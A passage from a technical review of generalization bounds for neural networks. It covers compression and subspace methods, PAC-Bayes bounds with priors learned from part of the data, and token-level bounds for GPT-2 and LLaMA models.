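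*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for a simple case. A "student" network with one hidden layer learns to imitate a smaller "teacher" from unlimited data. The paper defines the intrinsic dimension more strictly, as the smallest dimension at which a random plane contains a perfect solution with probability one. With ten inputs, 100 hidden units in the student and 20 in the teacher, the student has 1,200 weights and an intrinsic dimension between 260 and 320. Doubling the student's width would add 1,200 weights but only 100 dimensions.

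### Quantizing and encoding the coordinates

Li and colleagues noted that each of the d numbers would still take 32 bits and that quantization could reduce this. Lotfi and colleagues combined the two methods. They first trained w in the ordinary way. Then, for 30 more passes through the data, they replaced each coordinate with the nearest of L levels and adjusted the coordinates and the levels together. Rounding has no useful slope, so they used the straight-through estimator, which computes the network's output with rounded coordinates but ignores the rounding when updating w.

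Multiplying by a dense random matrix P takes about dD operations, which was too slow. Building P from two much smaller random matrices reduced this to about √(dD) and worked equally well.

Arithmetic coding, a standard method of data compression, then shortens the file by spending fewer bits on common levels. If a fraction p_k of the coordinates takes level k, the average cost per coordinate is close to the entropy H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. The length of the file in bits is

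l ≤ ⌈dH⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2

Each level takes 16 bits, and its frequency takes ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits. The initialization and the matrix P add no bits because a seed fixed in advance determines both.

Lotfi and colleagues chose the other settings after seeing which gave the best bound, so the file has to include them. The full search covered four learning rates, 18 values of d, five values of L and two ways of initializing the levels, for 720 combinations in all. Specifying one takes 10 bits, or about 7 nats. Trying them all and reporting the best therefore adds a negligible amount to a penalty of thousands of nats.

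### The MNIST bound step by step

For MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues used LeNet-5 with d = 1,000 coordinates and L = 7 levels. Each coordinate has an entropy of at most log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, so the coordinates take at most 2,808 bits. The levels and their frequencies add 7 × (16 + 10) = 182 bits. With 2 bits for rounding and 10 for the settings, the file has 3,002 bits, and marking its end adds about 23. The total is 3,025 bits, or 0.37 KB, close to the reported 0.38 KB. That is about 2,100 nats, or 0.035 nats for each of the 60,000 training images.

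If the quantized network had made no training errors, the bound would have been 1 − exp(−0.035), or 3.4%. Lotfi and colleagues obtained 11.6%, so by the KL inversion, the network must have misclassified about 4% of its training images. This bound applies to a single network without noise, unlike the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy.

The same calculation gives approximate training errors for the other datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All the priors here are independent of the data.

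| Dataset | Random guessing | Best earlier bound | Bound of Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed size | Implied training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 0.4 KB | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 0.8 KB | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 1.2 KB | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 4.1 KB | 63% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 46.3 KB | 73% |

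The earlier ImageNet bound is by Zhou and colleagues. The other earlier bounds come from a method by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which Lotfi and colleagues ran themselves on every dataset except MNIST. For ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues report 93.5% in their tables and 94.1% in their text.

Lotfi and colleagues report the bounds but not the compressed networks' test errors. The implied training errors are probably close to the test errors, because a network with so few adjustable numbers is unlikely to overfit much. They suggest that compression reduced accuracy considerably. Arora and colleagues' VGG-19 network had no training errors on CIFAR-10 and 7.55% error on held-out images, while Lotfi and colleagues' compressed network misclassifies nearly a third of its training images. On ImageNet, their compressed network is 87% smaller than the earlier compressed MobileNet, but its bound is only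 3 percentage points lower because its training error is about twice as high.

The improvement came mainly from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning but kept the quantization and coding, the bounds rose to 47.9% for MNIST and 100% for CIFAR-10. They could remove only about half of the CIFAR-10 network's weights before its accuracy fell significantly. In the student–teacher experiments of Araya and colleagues, pruned and retrained networks often needed fewer nonzero weights than a random subspace needed dimensions, but this comparison doesn't count the bits needed to record which weights are nonzero.

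### Changing the data and the network

A bound that helps to explain generalization should get worse when generalization does. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. They then shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random order. This didn't affect the fully connected network, which treats all pixel positions alike. The convolutional network relies on neighboring pixels belonging together, so it became much less compressible, and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. Li and colleagues had found the same effect on MNIST, where shuffling the pixels raised the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension from 290 to 1,400.

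This result is good evidence that the bound reflects a match between network and data. It also shows how far the code is from the universal prior that Lotfi and colleagues invoke. A program can undo the shuffling with a list of where each pixel went, which takes about 1.1 KB for the 1,024 pixel positions of a CIFAR-10 image. Shuffling therefore can't lengthen the shortest program by much more than that, however badly the convolutional network performs. "Compressible" here means compressible in a code built around a particular architecture, as Sterkenburg and colleagues would insist.

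A test with rotated digits supports the same interpretation. It compared a network with a built-in symmetry under rotations by multiples of 45 degrees to an ordinary network with almost the same number of weights, about 1.45 million. The symmetric network was more compressible and had a better bound on 12,000 rotated MNIST digits, but not on upright digits.

Transfer learning, which starts training from a network already trained on another dataset, also improved the bounds. Lotfi and colleagues replaced θ₀ with the pretrained weights, so the file only had to describe the changes to them. The bound remains valid because the pretraining used other data. Starting from ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1% and the CIFAR-100 bound from 94.6% to 81.3%. The CIFAR-10 file shrank only from 1.2 to 1.0 KB, so most of the gain came from a better fit, as the implied training error fell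 from about 32% to 14%. The bound covers only the second stage of training and leaves the pretraining unexplained. Lotfi and colleagues raise the same objection to priors learned from part of the training data.

Lotfi and colleagues then tested whether the randomness of SGD matters, since many researchers credit it with leading training to solutions that generalize. They trained some networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step. For MNIST, the best bound was 11.2% with full batches and 11.6% with SGD. For CIFAR-10, it was 75.3% with full batches and 74.7% with SGD for one architecture, and 61.4% and 58.2% for another. They conclude that the biases of SGD may help but are not necessary for understanding why networks generalize. Their evidence is convincing for networks confined to a small subspace, where the confinement itself keeps descriptions short,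 but weaker for ordinary training, which has no such limit.

The bound was least successful when tested on model size. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of their CIFAR-10 network from 4 to 192. Wider networks had higher compression ratios, but their compressed files still grew slowly with width. The best bound came from a network with slightly more weights than there were training images, although larger networks tend to generalize better in practice. With label noise and d fixed at 35,000, the bound did reproduce double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as networks get wider. Lotfi and colleagues expect the bound to worsen again at larger widths.

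### Why random labels do not compress

Lotfi and colleagues also shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10. Networks trained in small subspaces could not fit the shuffled labels, those trained in large ones compressed to files bigger than the list of labels, and every error bound was 100%. An appendix to their paper proves that random labels must have this effect. On MNIST, Li and colleagues had earlier needed 190,000 dimensions to memorize 50,000 random labels.

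Let |D| be the length of the plain list of labels, about 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10. There are fewer than 2^(|D|−c+1) files of at most |D| − c bits, and each one decodes to at most one list. The probability that a random list can be encoded in a file at least c bits shorter than |D| is therefore less than 2^(1−c), which is about one in a million for c = 21.

The second step turns a network into a description of the labels. Suppose that a network h gives each class a probability, and that the receiver already has the images. The sender transmits the network in K(h) bits and then the labels in a code built from its probabilities. The second part takes at most NLL + 1 bits, where NLL is the sum of log₂(1/probability) over the correct labels. The two parts together describe the list, so they can't be much shorter than |D|. With probability at least 1 − δ,

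K(h) ≥ |D| − NLL − log₂(1/δ) − 2

If a network confidently predicts every shuffled training label, its NLL is close to zero, so its description must be at least about as long as the list of labels. The vacuous bounds on shuffled labels were therefore practically certain in advance, which makes this a weaker test than the one with shuffled pixels. Real labels can be compressed, and the network that did this best reduced the CIFAR-10 labels from 20.3 KB to 8.6 KB, including its own description.

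Zhou and colleagues proved a related result that also covers partial overfitting. If a classifier makes far fewer errors on training examples than on new ones, its errors help to identify which of two examples was in the training set. To do this across the whole training set, the classifier must contain information about it, so the entropy of the trained classifier has a lower bound that depends on the degree of overfitting and the number of examples. They also pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Removing half the weights caused essentially no drop in training accuracy, even when every label was random, so moderate pruning provides little evidence about generalization. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster in networks trained with a larger share of random labels.

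### What follows for ordinary training

Lotfi and colleagues describe their bounds, in the paper's title, as tight enough to explain generalization. For the compressed networks this is partly right. The bound covers all of training from a random start, and it changes as it should when pixels are shuffled or digits are rotated. But about 26 of the 58 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 bound come from the penalty term, and the bound gets the effect of model size wrong. The larger problem is that Lotfi and colleagues trained these networks to be compressible and gave up much of their accuracy to do so. Ordinary training adjusts every weight and often fits the training set perfectly, without explicitly favoring networks that compress to a short file.

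Lotfi and colleagues claim less in the paper than its title suggests, writing that they are only "scratching the surface" of explaining generalization. They leave open whether the performance of compressed networks can be used to bound the error of uncompressed ones. They show that compressible networks generalize but "make no claims about the reverse direction", so a network could generalize without being compressible.

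*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues from the compressed network to the original one, and *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) develops another bound for the original network. Such a guarantee is therefore possible in principle, but the bounds of Arora and colleagues were already vacuous for a network like VGG-19.

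Araya and colleagues observe that the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues apply only once someone has a compressed network and knows its size. Their own bound for random subspaces uses the dimension d instead of a compressed size, but it requires a limit, fixed in advance, on the size of the weights, and a limit on how fast the loss can change with them. Their experiments also show that training can fail to find a solution that exists in a subspace. With 20 inputs, gradient descent succeeded at about the dimension the theory predicts, but with 30 and 50 inputs it needed more dimensions than the theoretical upper limit.

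The looser bound of Zhou and colleagues is in one respect more direct evidence on the Occam account's first claim. They trained a MobileNet in the ordinary way, then pruned, retrained and quantized it, so the network with the short description is derived from an ordinary one. Lotfi and colleagues instead trained their from-scratch networks entirely within a random subspace of a few thousand dimensions. Their success shows that solutions of moderate accuracy are common enough for such a subspace to contain one. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training ends near such a solution, but as Li and colleagues caution, these experiments measure the dimension of the set of solutions, not its volume, so they do not show how likely training is to end there.

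## Priors learned from part of the training data

A prior centered on random weights is a poor guess at where training will end, so the KL divergence between posterior and prior is large. Training the prior on some of the data gives a much better guess. The analyst divides the n training examples into two parts, A with m examples and B with the other n − m, trains a network on A, and centers the prior P_A on its weights. The posterior Q may then depend on all the examples, but the bound counts errors only on B. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

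kl( R̂_B(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_A) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ) / (n − m)

Here R̂_B(Q) is the error rate on B, and kl is the divergence between two error rates that Dziugaite and Roy inverted.

Learning P_A from A is consistent with the rule that the prior must be chosen before the data, because A and B are independent. Once A is known, P_A is a fixed distribution with respect to B, and the usual theorem applies to the n − m examples in B. The bound holds simultaneously for every Q, including one trained on both A and B. The empirical risk must be computed on B alone, because P_A depends on A. If A were included, a prior centered on a network that had memorized A would allow Q to have low empirical risk on those examples with little KL divergence from the prior.

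When all the variances are equal, as in Pitas's simplest version, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the centers of the prior and posterior. With a learned prior, this is only the distance the weights move once B is added, rather than the whole distance covered in training, as with a random prior. But the divisor also falls from n to n − m, so using half the data for the prior doubles the effect of each remaining nat of KL divergence.

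Dziugaite had earlier studied a way to use the same data for the prior and the bound, without a split. It learns the prior by a differentially private method, which limits how much any one example can affect the result, and the bound then needs a correction for the reuse. Splitting has worked better in practice. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the private method gave a bound of 21% for a stochastic network with 12% test error. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) used a split and obtained a bound of 2.8% for the same architecture, with 2.0% test error.

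They trained the prior's center in the ordinary way, using dropout (randomly switching off units) because it overfitted easily. Then they started the posterior at the prior and minimized a PAC-Bayes bound. At low error rates, two of their training objectives are closer to the KL inversion than the square-root form that Dziugaite and Roy used. The table gives the lowest bound for each setting, at 96.5% confidence.

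| Network | Data used for the prior | KL divergence per example (nats) | Test error, prior's center | Test error, stochastic network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 0.138 | 87.9% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.0010 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 0.104 | 94.8% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.55% |
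| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.0007 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.0003 | 14.9% | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The 15-layer network has about 13 million weights. Without a learned prior, the same method gave the 89.9% bound on CIFAR-10 that Lotfi and colleagues improved on.

### The best possible prior

A learned prior might seem to be a makeshift for someone who doesn't know the data distribution. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, showed that it can beat every prior that such knowledge would allow. They took a fixed learning method, which turns a training set S into a posterior Q(S), and a linear version of the bound:

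R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n )

where β is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. Among priors that use no training data, the one that makes this bound lowest on average is the average of Q(S) over all possible training sets. They call it the oracle prior, since computing it requires knowing the distribution. The average KL divergence from it equals the mutual information I(w; S), the number of nats that the weights w reveal about the training set.

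With a split, the best prior is the average of Q(S) over all training sets that contain A. The average divergence falls to I(w; B | A), the information the weights contain about B given A. The divisor also falls, from n to n − m, so the split reduces the ratio only if I(w; B | A)/(n − m) is less than I(w; S)/n. This requires the weights to contain more information per example about A than about the rest. If training treated all examples alike, the split could not improve on the oracle prior. Even when the ratio is smaller, the gain must outweigh a small loss from estimating the risk on fewer examples and any tendency of the network to do worse on B than on the whole training set.

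Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a case in which splitting the data is essential. A linear classifier is trained on 100 examples, using each once, with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and most input coordinates are pure noise. The noise that enters the weights depends on the squares of the step sizes, and the first 24 examples account for 98% of the sum of these squares. The average bound is at least about 1.1 with the oracle prior, which is vacuous, but at most about 0.15 with the best prior that can depend on the first 24 examples.

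They then looked for the same effect in real networks. They ran SGD on the full training set and again on just the first part of it, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples at the start. The more data the second run had, the better its weights predicted those of the first. They concluded that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training. On MNIST, the distance between the prior and the final weights, relative to the number of examples left for the bound, was smallest when the prior was trained on more than 20% of the data for a fully connected network and less than 10% for LeNet-5. When the prior was trained on 40% of the data, adding fresh data from outside the training set brought it no closer to the final weights.

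Some of their bounds apply to noisy networks centered on the weights that SGD found, without a second optimization to move them. The best of these bounds on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for Zhou and colleagues. The bounds got looser as SGD ran longer and its training error fell, which suggests that late training changes the weights in ways that can't be predicted from the first part of the data.

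When Dziugaite and colleagues trained the posterior to minimize the bound instead, the bounds were much tighter. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the bound fell from 30.3% with a random prior to 3.1% with a prior trained on 70% of the data, and test error fell from 11.6% to 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, the best bound was about 23% for a stochastic network with about 20% error. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave about 16% error.

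### Testing the prior directly

Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds with learned priors, using their compression method to encode the change from the prior to the final network. The CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2% to 16.6%, and the bounds for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet fell to 44.4% and 40.9%. But the best setting in every case was a subspace of dimension zero, so the final network was the prior's center and the bound was essentially a held-out bound with B as the test set.

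They argue that the other bounds with learned priors are strong for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and applied Hoeffding's inequality directly. The resulting bounds matched or beat the PAC-Bayes bounds of both Dziugaite et al. and Pérez-Ortiz et al.

The table above is enough to check this for the 15-layer network. When half the data goes to the prior, 25,000 images remain. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's penalty is

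√( ln 20 / 50,000 ) = 0.0077

or about 0.8 percentage points. The prior's center misclassified 16.9% of the separate test images, and its error on the 25,000 should be close to that. The held-out bound would therefore be about 17.7%, against 19.5% from PAC-Bayes. With 70% of the data in the prior, the figures are 15.9% and 16.7%. A fair comparison should allow for choosing the prior's settings by looking at B, but even a choice among 1,000 priors raises the first penalty only to 1.4 points.

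On MNIST, applying Hoeffding's inequality to held-out data gives an error bound of about 1.75% for the convolutional network, slightly worse than the PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55%. This is only because the inequality's square-root form is loose when errors are rare. Inverting the KL divergence on the same held-out data gives about 1.2%.

In most rows of the table with a learned prior, the posterior is no better than the prior's center. For a 9-layer CIFAR-10 network, the prior was trained on half the data and had 25.2% test error. One training objective produced a posterior with 23.1% error, but its bound was 37.3%. Another gave 25.4% error and a bound of 29.0%. A held-out bound for the prior alone would have been about 26%. In the case where the posterior improved, the PAC-Bayes penalty for learning from the other half of the data, B, was far larger than the improvement.

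### Certifying a model and explaining it

A certificate limits the error of a particular model, whereas an explanation must identify something about the data, the network or the training that implies low error. A held-out bound is only a certificate, because it would be the same for any classifier that made the same number of errors on B, regardless of how it was found. Dziugaite and colleagues call such bounds "useless for understanding".

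The tiny KL divergence on MNIST shows that the posterior has a very short description given the network trained on A, the part of the training data used to learn the prior. It puts no limit on the description length of that network in a code fixed before seeing any data. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a bound with a learned prior cannot yield a shorter encoding of all the training labels, as one with a data-independent prior can, because the receiver would need the labels in A to reconstruct the prior. A network trained on half of CIFAR-10 has already learned to generalize, and the bound starts from there, much as it would with a pretrained network.

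These results are therefore weak evidence for the Occam account's first claim, about short descriptions, and offer no direct support for its second, about Bayesian inference. A prior centered on the output of SGD has whatever biases SGD has, and the bound does not require a bias toward simplicity.

Dziugaite and colleagues defend the explanatory value of learned priors on narrower grounds. A held-out bound applies to a model that never used the held-out data B, whereas their posterior depends on all the data. A small KL divergence between the posterior and the learned prior shows that the rest of the data hardly moved the weights, which is a form of stability. They don't develop this argument, but their bounds centered on SGD's own weights help locate the part of the data that determines the solution, which a held-out test cannot do. The bounds do not explain why that solution is a good one.

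Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use the bounds as certificates. They aim at "self-certified learning", in which one dataset is used both to train a model and to guarantee its error, with no test set. They also used the bounds to choose between models. In more than 600 runs with different settings on a tenth of MNIST, models with smaller bounds tended to have lower test error. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight certificates on six datasets. The 15-layer network had a test error of 14.8%, close to the 14.1% from ordinary training. But the network at the prior's center already had a test error of 14.9%, and a held-out test could have certified it with a smaller bound. For large datasets, using every example has only a small advantage.

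### When data are scarce

The advantage should be greatest when there are too few examples to spare any for testing. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* examines this case with artificial classification tasks that have one input variable and 30 or 60 examples each. To make the bounds as tight as possible, it uses 80,000 practice tasks to optimize the learning method, separately for PAC-Bayes and held-out bounds. It also uses them to optimize the prior and, in some versions, the form of the PAC-Bayes bound.

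The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the examples to learn the prior, were slightly tighter than any held-out bound computed by inverting the KL divergence (the Chernoff bound). But the tightest guarantees came from a held-out bound that uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of test errors. With one error on 18 test examples, at 90% confidence, the exact calculation limits the true error rate to about 20%, while the Chernoff bound gives about 24%.

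The paper also proves that this disadvantage comes from the standard PAC-Bayes argument. When the posterior equals the prior, no bound from the usual general theorem can be tighter on average than the Chernoff bound, so none can match the exact bound, and a tighter PAC-Bayes bound would need a different proof.

However, the held-out method's tighter guarantee came with a worse classifier. The method used 40% of the examples for training and the rest for testing, and its true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes method, which learned from all of them. Someone with 30 examples may reasonably prefer the more accurate classifier, even though its guarantee is slightly weaker.

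## Language models bounded by documents, then by tokens

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that has served as a test case for these bounds, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.62 bits per token. A bound on the average loss is vacuous if it is no lower than that.

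The compression bound does not apply to language models without changes. Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a fixed range, but log loss has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability of almost zero. Tokens are also far from independent, since each one depends on the text before it. Whole documents are closer to independent draws, but there are far fewer documents than weights. The UCI Machine Learning Repository counts 8,013,769 documents in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages modeled on GPT-2's training data, while even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights.

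### Documents as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first nonvacuous bounds for pretrained language models, in a paper they had posted in 2023. They treated each document as one example and its average loss per token as the loss. To cap the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

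p_h(token) = (1 − α) p(token) + α/V

This is called prediction smoothing. With α = 0.1, every token has a probability of at least 0.1/50,257, so no loss exceeds about 18.9 bits. Smoothing can also raise the loss on a token, but by at most log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. A smaller α adds less loss on ordinary tokens but allows larger losses on surprising ones. The range of the loss, Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), multiplies the whole penalty, so they searched a grid of values for the α that gave the lowest bound.

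At α = 0.1, the range is 18.8 bits. With 8 million documents, a model file of 8 KB adds 1 bit per token to the bound, and a file of 200 KB adds 5 bits. Storing all 124 million weights of the smallest GPT-2 at 2 bits each would add about 61 bits, four times the loss of random guessing.

Random subspaces, which had worked for image classifiers, were the starting point for a more severe kind of compression. Lotfi and colleagues combined them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that engineers use to adjust large models cheaply. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product AB of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, an A and B of rank 4 contain 8,192 numbers, compared with about a million in the full matrix. The combined method, SubLoRA, writes the weights as

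θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

where θ₀, P and w have the same meaning as for the image classifiers, except that Pw now gives the entries of all the thin matrices. The file again contains only the quantized and coded coordinates of w and the settings. If w has 50,000 coordinates at 3 bits each, the file takes 18 KB and adds about 1.5 bits to the bound.

Running a model on 8 million documents for every candidate bound would be slow. Lotfi and colleagues instead ran it on a random sample of n documents, which made the computation 900 times faster, and added a margin of Δ √( ln(1/δ₂) / 2n ), where δ₂ is the probability they allow of the margin being too small. Because they draw the sample after training and independently of it, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the one finished model, and the margin does not depend on the model's size. For 10,000 documents, the margin is about 0.23 bits.

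SubLoRA gave the best document-level bound. Bounds were vacuous for the original GPT-2 and for models that kept enough trainable parameters to write good text.

The largest model with a nonvacuous bound had 849 million weights. Lotfi and colleagues found that larger models had better bounds and were more compressible. SubLoRA makes this possible because the file contains w rather than the weights, so a larger model does not automatically need a longer file.

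After compression, the models could no longer write coherent text. One sample from the GPT-2 model with the best document-level bound begins "th he the startedt at its" and continues with common words and punctuation in no grammatical order. The bound therefore shows only that a network with a very short description can learn some regularities of English, such as which words are frequent. It applies to the compressed model, which is too degraded to be useful, and not to the ordinary GPT-2.

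### Tokens as examples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses individual tokens as the sample instead of documents. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, or roughly 1,100 per document. Since the penalty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this change divides it by 34. For the 2-bit version of GPT-2, the penalty would add 61 bits to a document-level bound but adds 1.8 bits to a token-level one.

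To bound the loss at the token level, Lotfi and colleagues kept the text in order and used a martingale. A simple alternative would be to collect a pool of contexts with their next tokens, train on a random part of the pool, and bound the loss on the whole pool. The random selection would make the examples independent, but language models aren't trained on scattered tokens, and the bound would cover only the pool.

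A martingale models a gambler's running total in a fair game. The gambler may choose each bet based on everything that has happened so far, and the outcomes may depend on one another, but the expected gain at every step, given the past, is zero. Azuma's inequality bounds the probability that the total strays far from zero when each gain has a limited range, and the bound is the same as Hoeffding's for independent gains.

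Now fix a model h before seeing the text. After the first i − 1 tokens, the model's predictions for token i are settled, and so is its expected loss, which is an average over the tokens that might come next, weighted by their true probabilities. The actual loss will be higher or lower. The gain at step i is the expected loss minus the actual loss. However strongly the tokens depend on one another, this difference averages zero once the preceding text is given, so the differences form a fair game. Azuma's inequality gives

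P( average difference > t ) ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ̂²)

where m is the number of tokens and Δ̂ is the root mean square of the ranges of the loss at each position. The rest of the proof is the same as for the ordinary compression bound, and the result holds for every model at once, including one trained on the text:

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ̂ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Lotfi and colleagues joined the documents with end-of-document markers and prevented the model from using text before the latest marker as context.

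The ranges can differ from token to token because the smoothing now does too. A small extra layer of the network sets a separate α for each position, replacing the single α for the whole text, and smooths more where a confident prediction would be risky. This noticeably lowered the bounds. Strictly, it leaves a small gap in the proof, because Azuma's inequality in its usual form needs ranges fixed in advance, and these depend on the text. A union bound over a grid of possible values of Δ̂ would close the gap. It would add only a few nats, which is negligible beside the millions in the model's description.

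### Codes that keep more of the model

With a penalty this small, the training loss makes up most of the bound, so compressing a model as heavily as SubLoRA does raises the loss by more than it lowers the penalty. Lotfi and colleagues compared several less aggressive ways of compressing GPT-2. They applied LoRA to all the linear layers instead of only some. They also tried two other structures for the weight matrices, which are easiest to see in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix.

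A Kronecker product builds the matrix from two small ones by replacing each entry of the first with a copy of the second, multiplied by that entry. Two 32 × 32 matrices are enough, so 2,048 numbers determine about a million weights. A Monarch matrix is the product of two matrices, each zero except for 32 blocks of 32 × 32 along the diagonal, with the coordinates reshuffled in between. It has 65,536 adjustable numbers, one-sixteenth as many as the full matrix, and is much less constrained than a Kronecker product.

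They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on OpenWebText with each structure, then quantized and coded the trained parameters. They also took OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained in the ordinary way, and only quantized it. The top-k error in the table is the share of predictions in which the correct token is not among the model's k most probable tokens.

| Method for GPT-2 with 124 million weights | Loss bound (bits per token) | Top-1 error bound | Top-100 error bound |
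|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA, original version | 10.49 | 90.4% | 49.8% |
| SubLoRA, all linear layers | 10.44 | 89.4% | 49.8% |
| Kronecker in a random subspace | 10.02 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Kronecker | 8.03 | 80.8% | 30.1% |
| LoRA | 7.85 | 78.2% | 31.6% |
| Monarch | 7.65 | 75.9% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary training, then quantization | 7.61 | 74.8% | 27.0% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

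Every method that used a random subspace did worse than every method that didn't. The best bound came from the model with unaltered training, which generates recognizable English. Its sample reads like a press release about a medical study and mentions an invented research center for "Bioethomics". A model that always chose uniformly among about 195 tokens would have a loss of 7.61 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether simple statistics of the text could produce such a bound. A Markov chain of order k predicts the next token from counts of which tokens followed the previous k tokens elsewhere. They computed bounds for chains of several orders and for versions of GPT-2 limited to the previous k tokens.

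| Tokens of context | GPT-2 bound (bits per token) | Markov chain bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The best Markov chain reaches 10.5 bits, so GPT-2's 7.6 cannot come from word frequencies and word pairs alone. But most of the improvement is already present with four tokens of context, and extending the context to 1,024 tokens lowers the bound by only 0.3 bits. The bound is therefore good evidence that the compressed model has learned short phrases, but much weaker evidence about longer passages. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the longer Markov chains, which were trained on a million tokens and guessed uniformly in unfamiliar contexts. A practical Markov chain would use a shorter context instead.

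### Models with up to 70 billion weights

For larger models, Lotfi and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA models. Other researchers had already quantized these with QuIP#, which rounds weights to 2, 3 or 4 bits. Such methods first rotate the weights randomly, which makes rounding less harmful, and then choose the rounding so that each layer's outputs change as little as possible on a sample of typical inputs. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the quantized files with gzip and used the compressed lengths in the bound.

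The losses were computed on Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens from web pages, code, scientific papers and reference text. Guessing uniformly at random from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

| Model | Loss bound, 2-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Top-1 error bound, 2-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 | 47.6% |
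| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA1-65B | 6.10 | 6.73 | 7.27 | 56.6% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 | 56.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 6.40 | 7.08 | 7.68 | 58.3% |

The paper's main text gives 6.39 bits for LLaMA2-70B, but its appendix shows that this figure is for the chat version. Chat models have worse bounds than base models of the same size, presumably because training for dialogue makes them worse at predicting ordinary web text.

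The 4.28-bit bound for LLaMA2-7B consists of roughly 2.9 bits of training loss, plus two additions. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take 14 billion bits, and with 10% smoothing and 1.2 trillion tokens, a file of this length adds a penalty of about 1.2 bits. Lotfi and colleagues estimated the training loss from 10,000 sampled tokens, which adds another 0.2 bits. A model with ten times as many weights has a length penalty about three times as large. This increase outweighs the small reduction in loss, so the 70-billion-weight model has a worse bound.

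The same arithmetic shows that these results need little compression. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for storing such models, the penalty for LLaMA2-7B would be about 3.3 bits and the bound about 6.4, still less than half the loss of random guessing. The bound is nonvacuous mainly because there are 170 tokens for every weight. Classical theory would have predicted good generalization with so many tokens per weight, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's networks had many more weights than examples and needed a special explanation.

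The LLaMA bounds are weaker evidence for the Occam account's first claim than their size suggests. They show that a useful model has a short description compared with the amount of text, but this follows almost entirely from the number of weights. They also show that 2 bits per weight are enough for low loss, so most of an ordinary trained model's storage is unnecessary. Still, a file of nearly two gigabytes is not a simple hypothesis in any everyday sense, and these bounds don't indicate how much shorter the shortest program would be.

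### What the token bound covers

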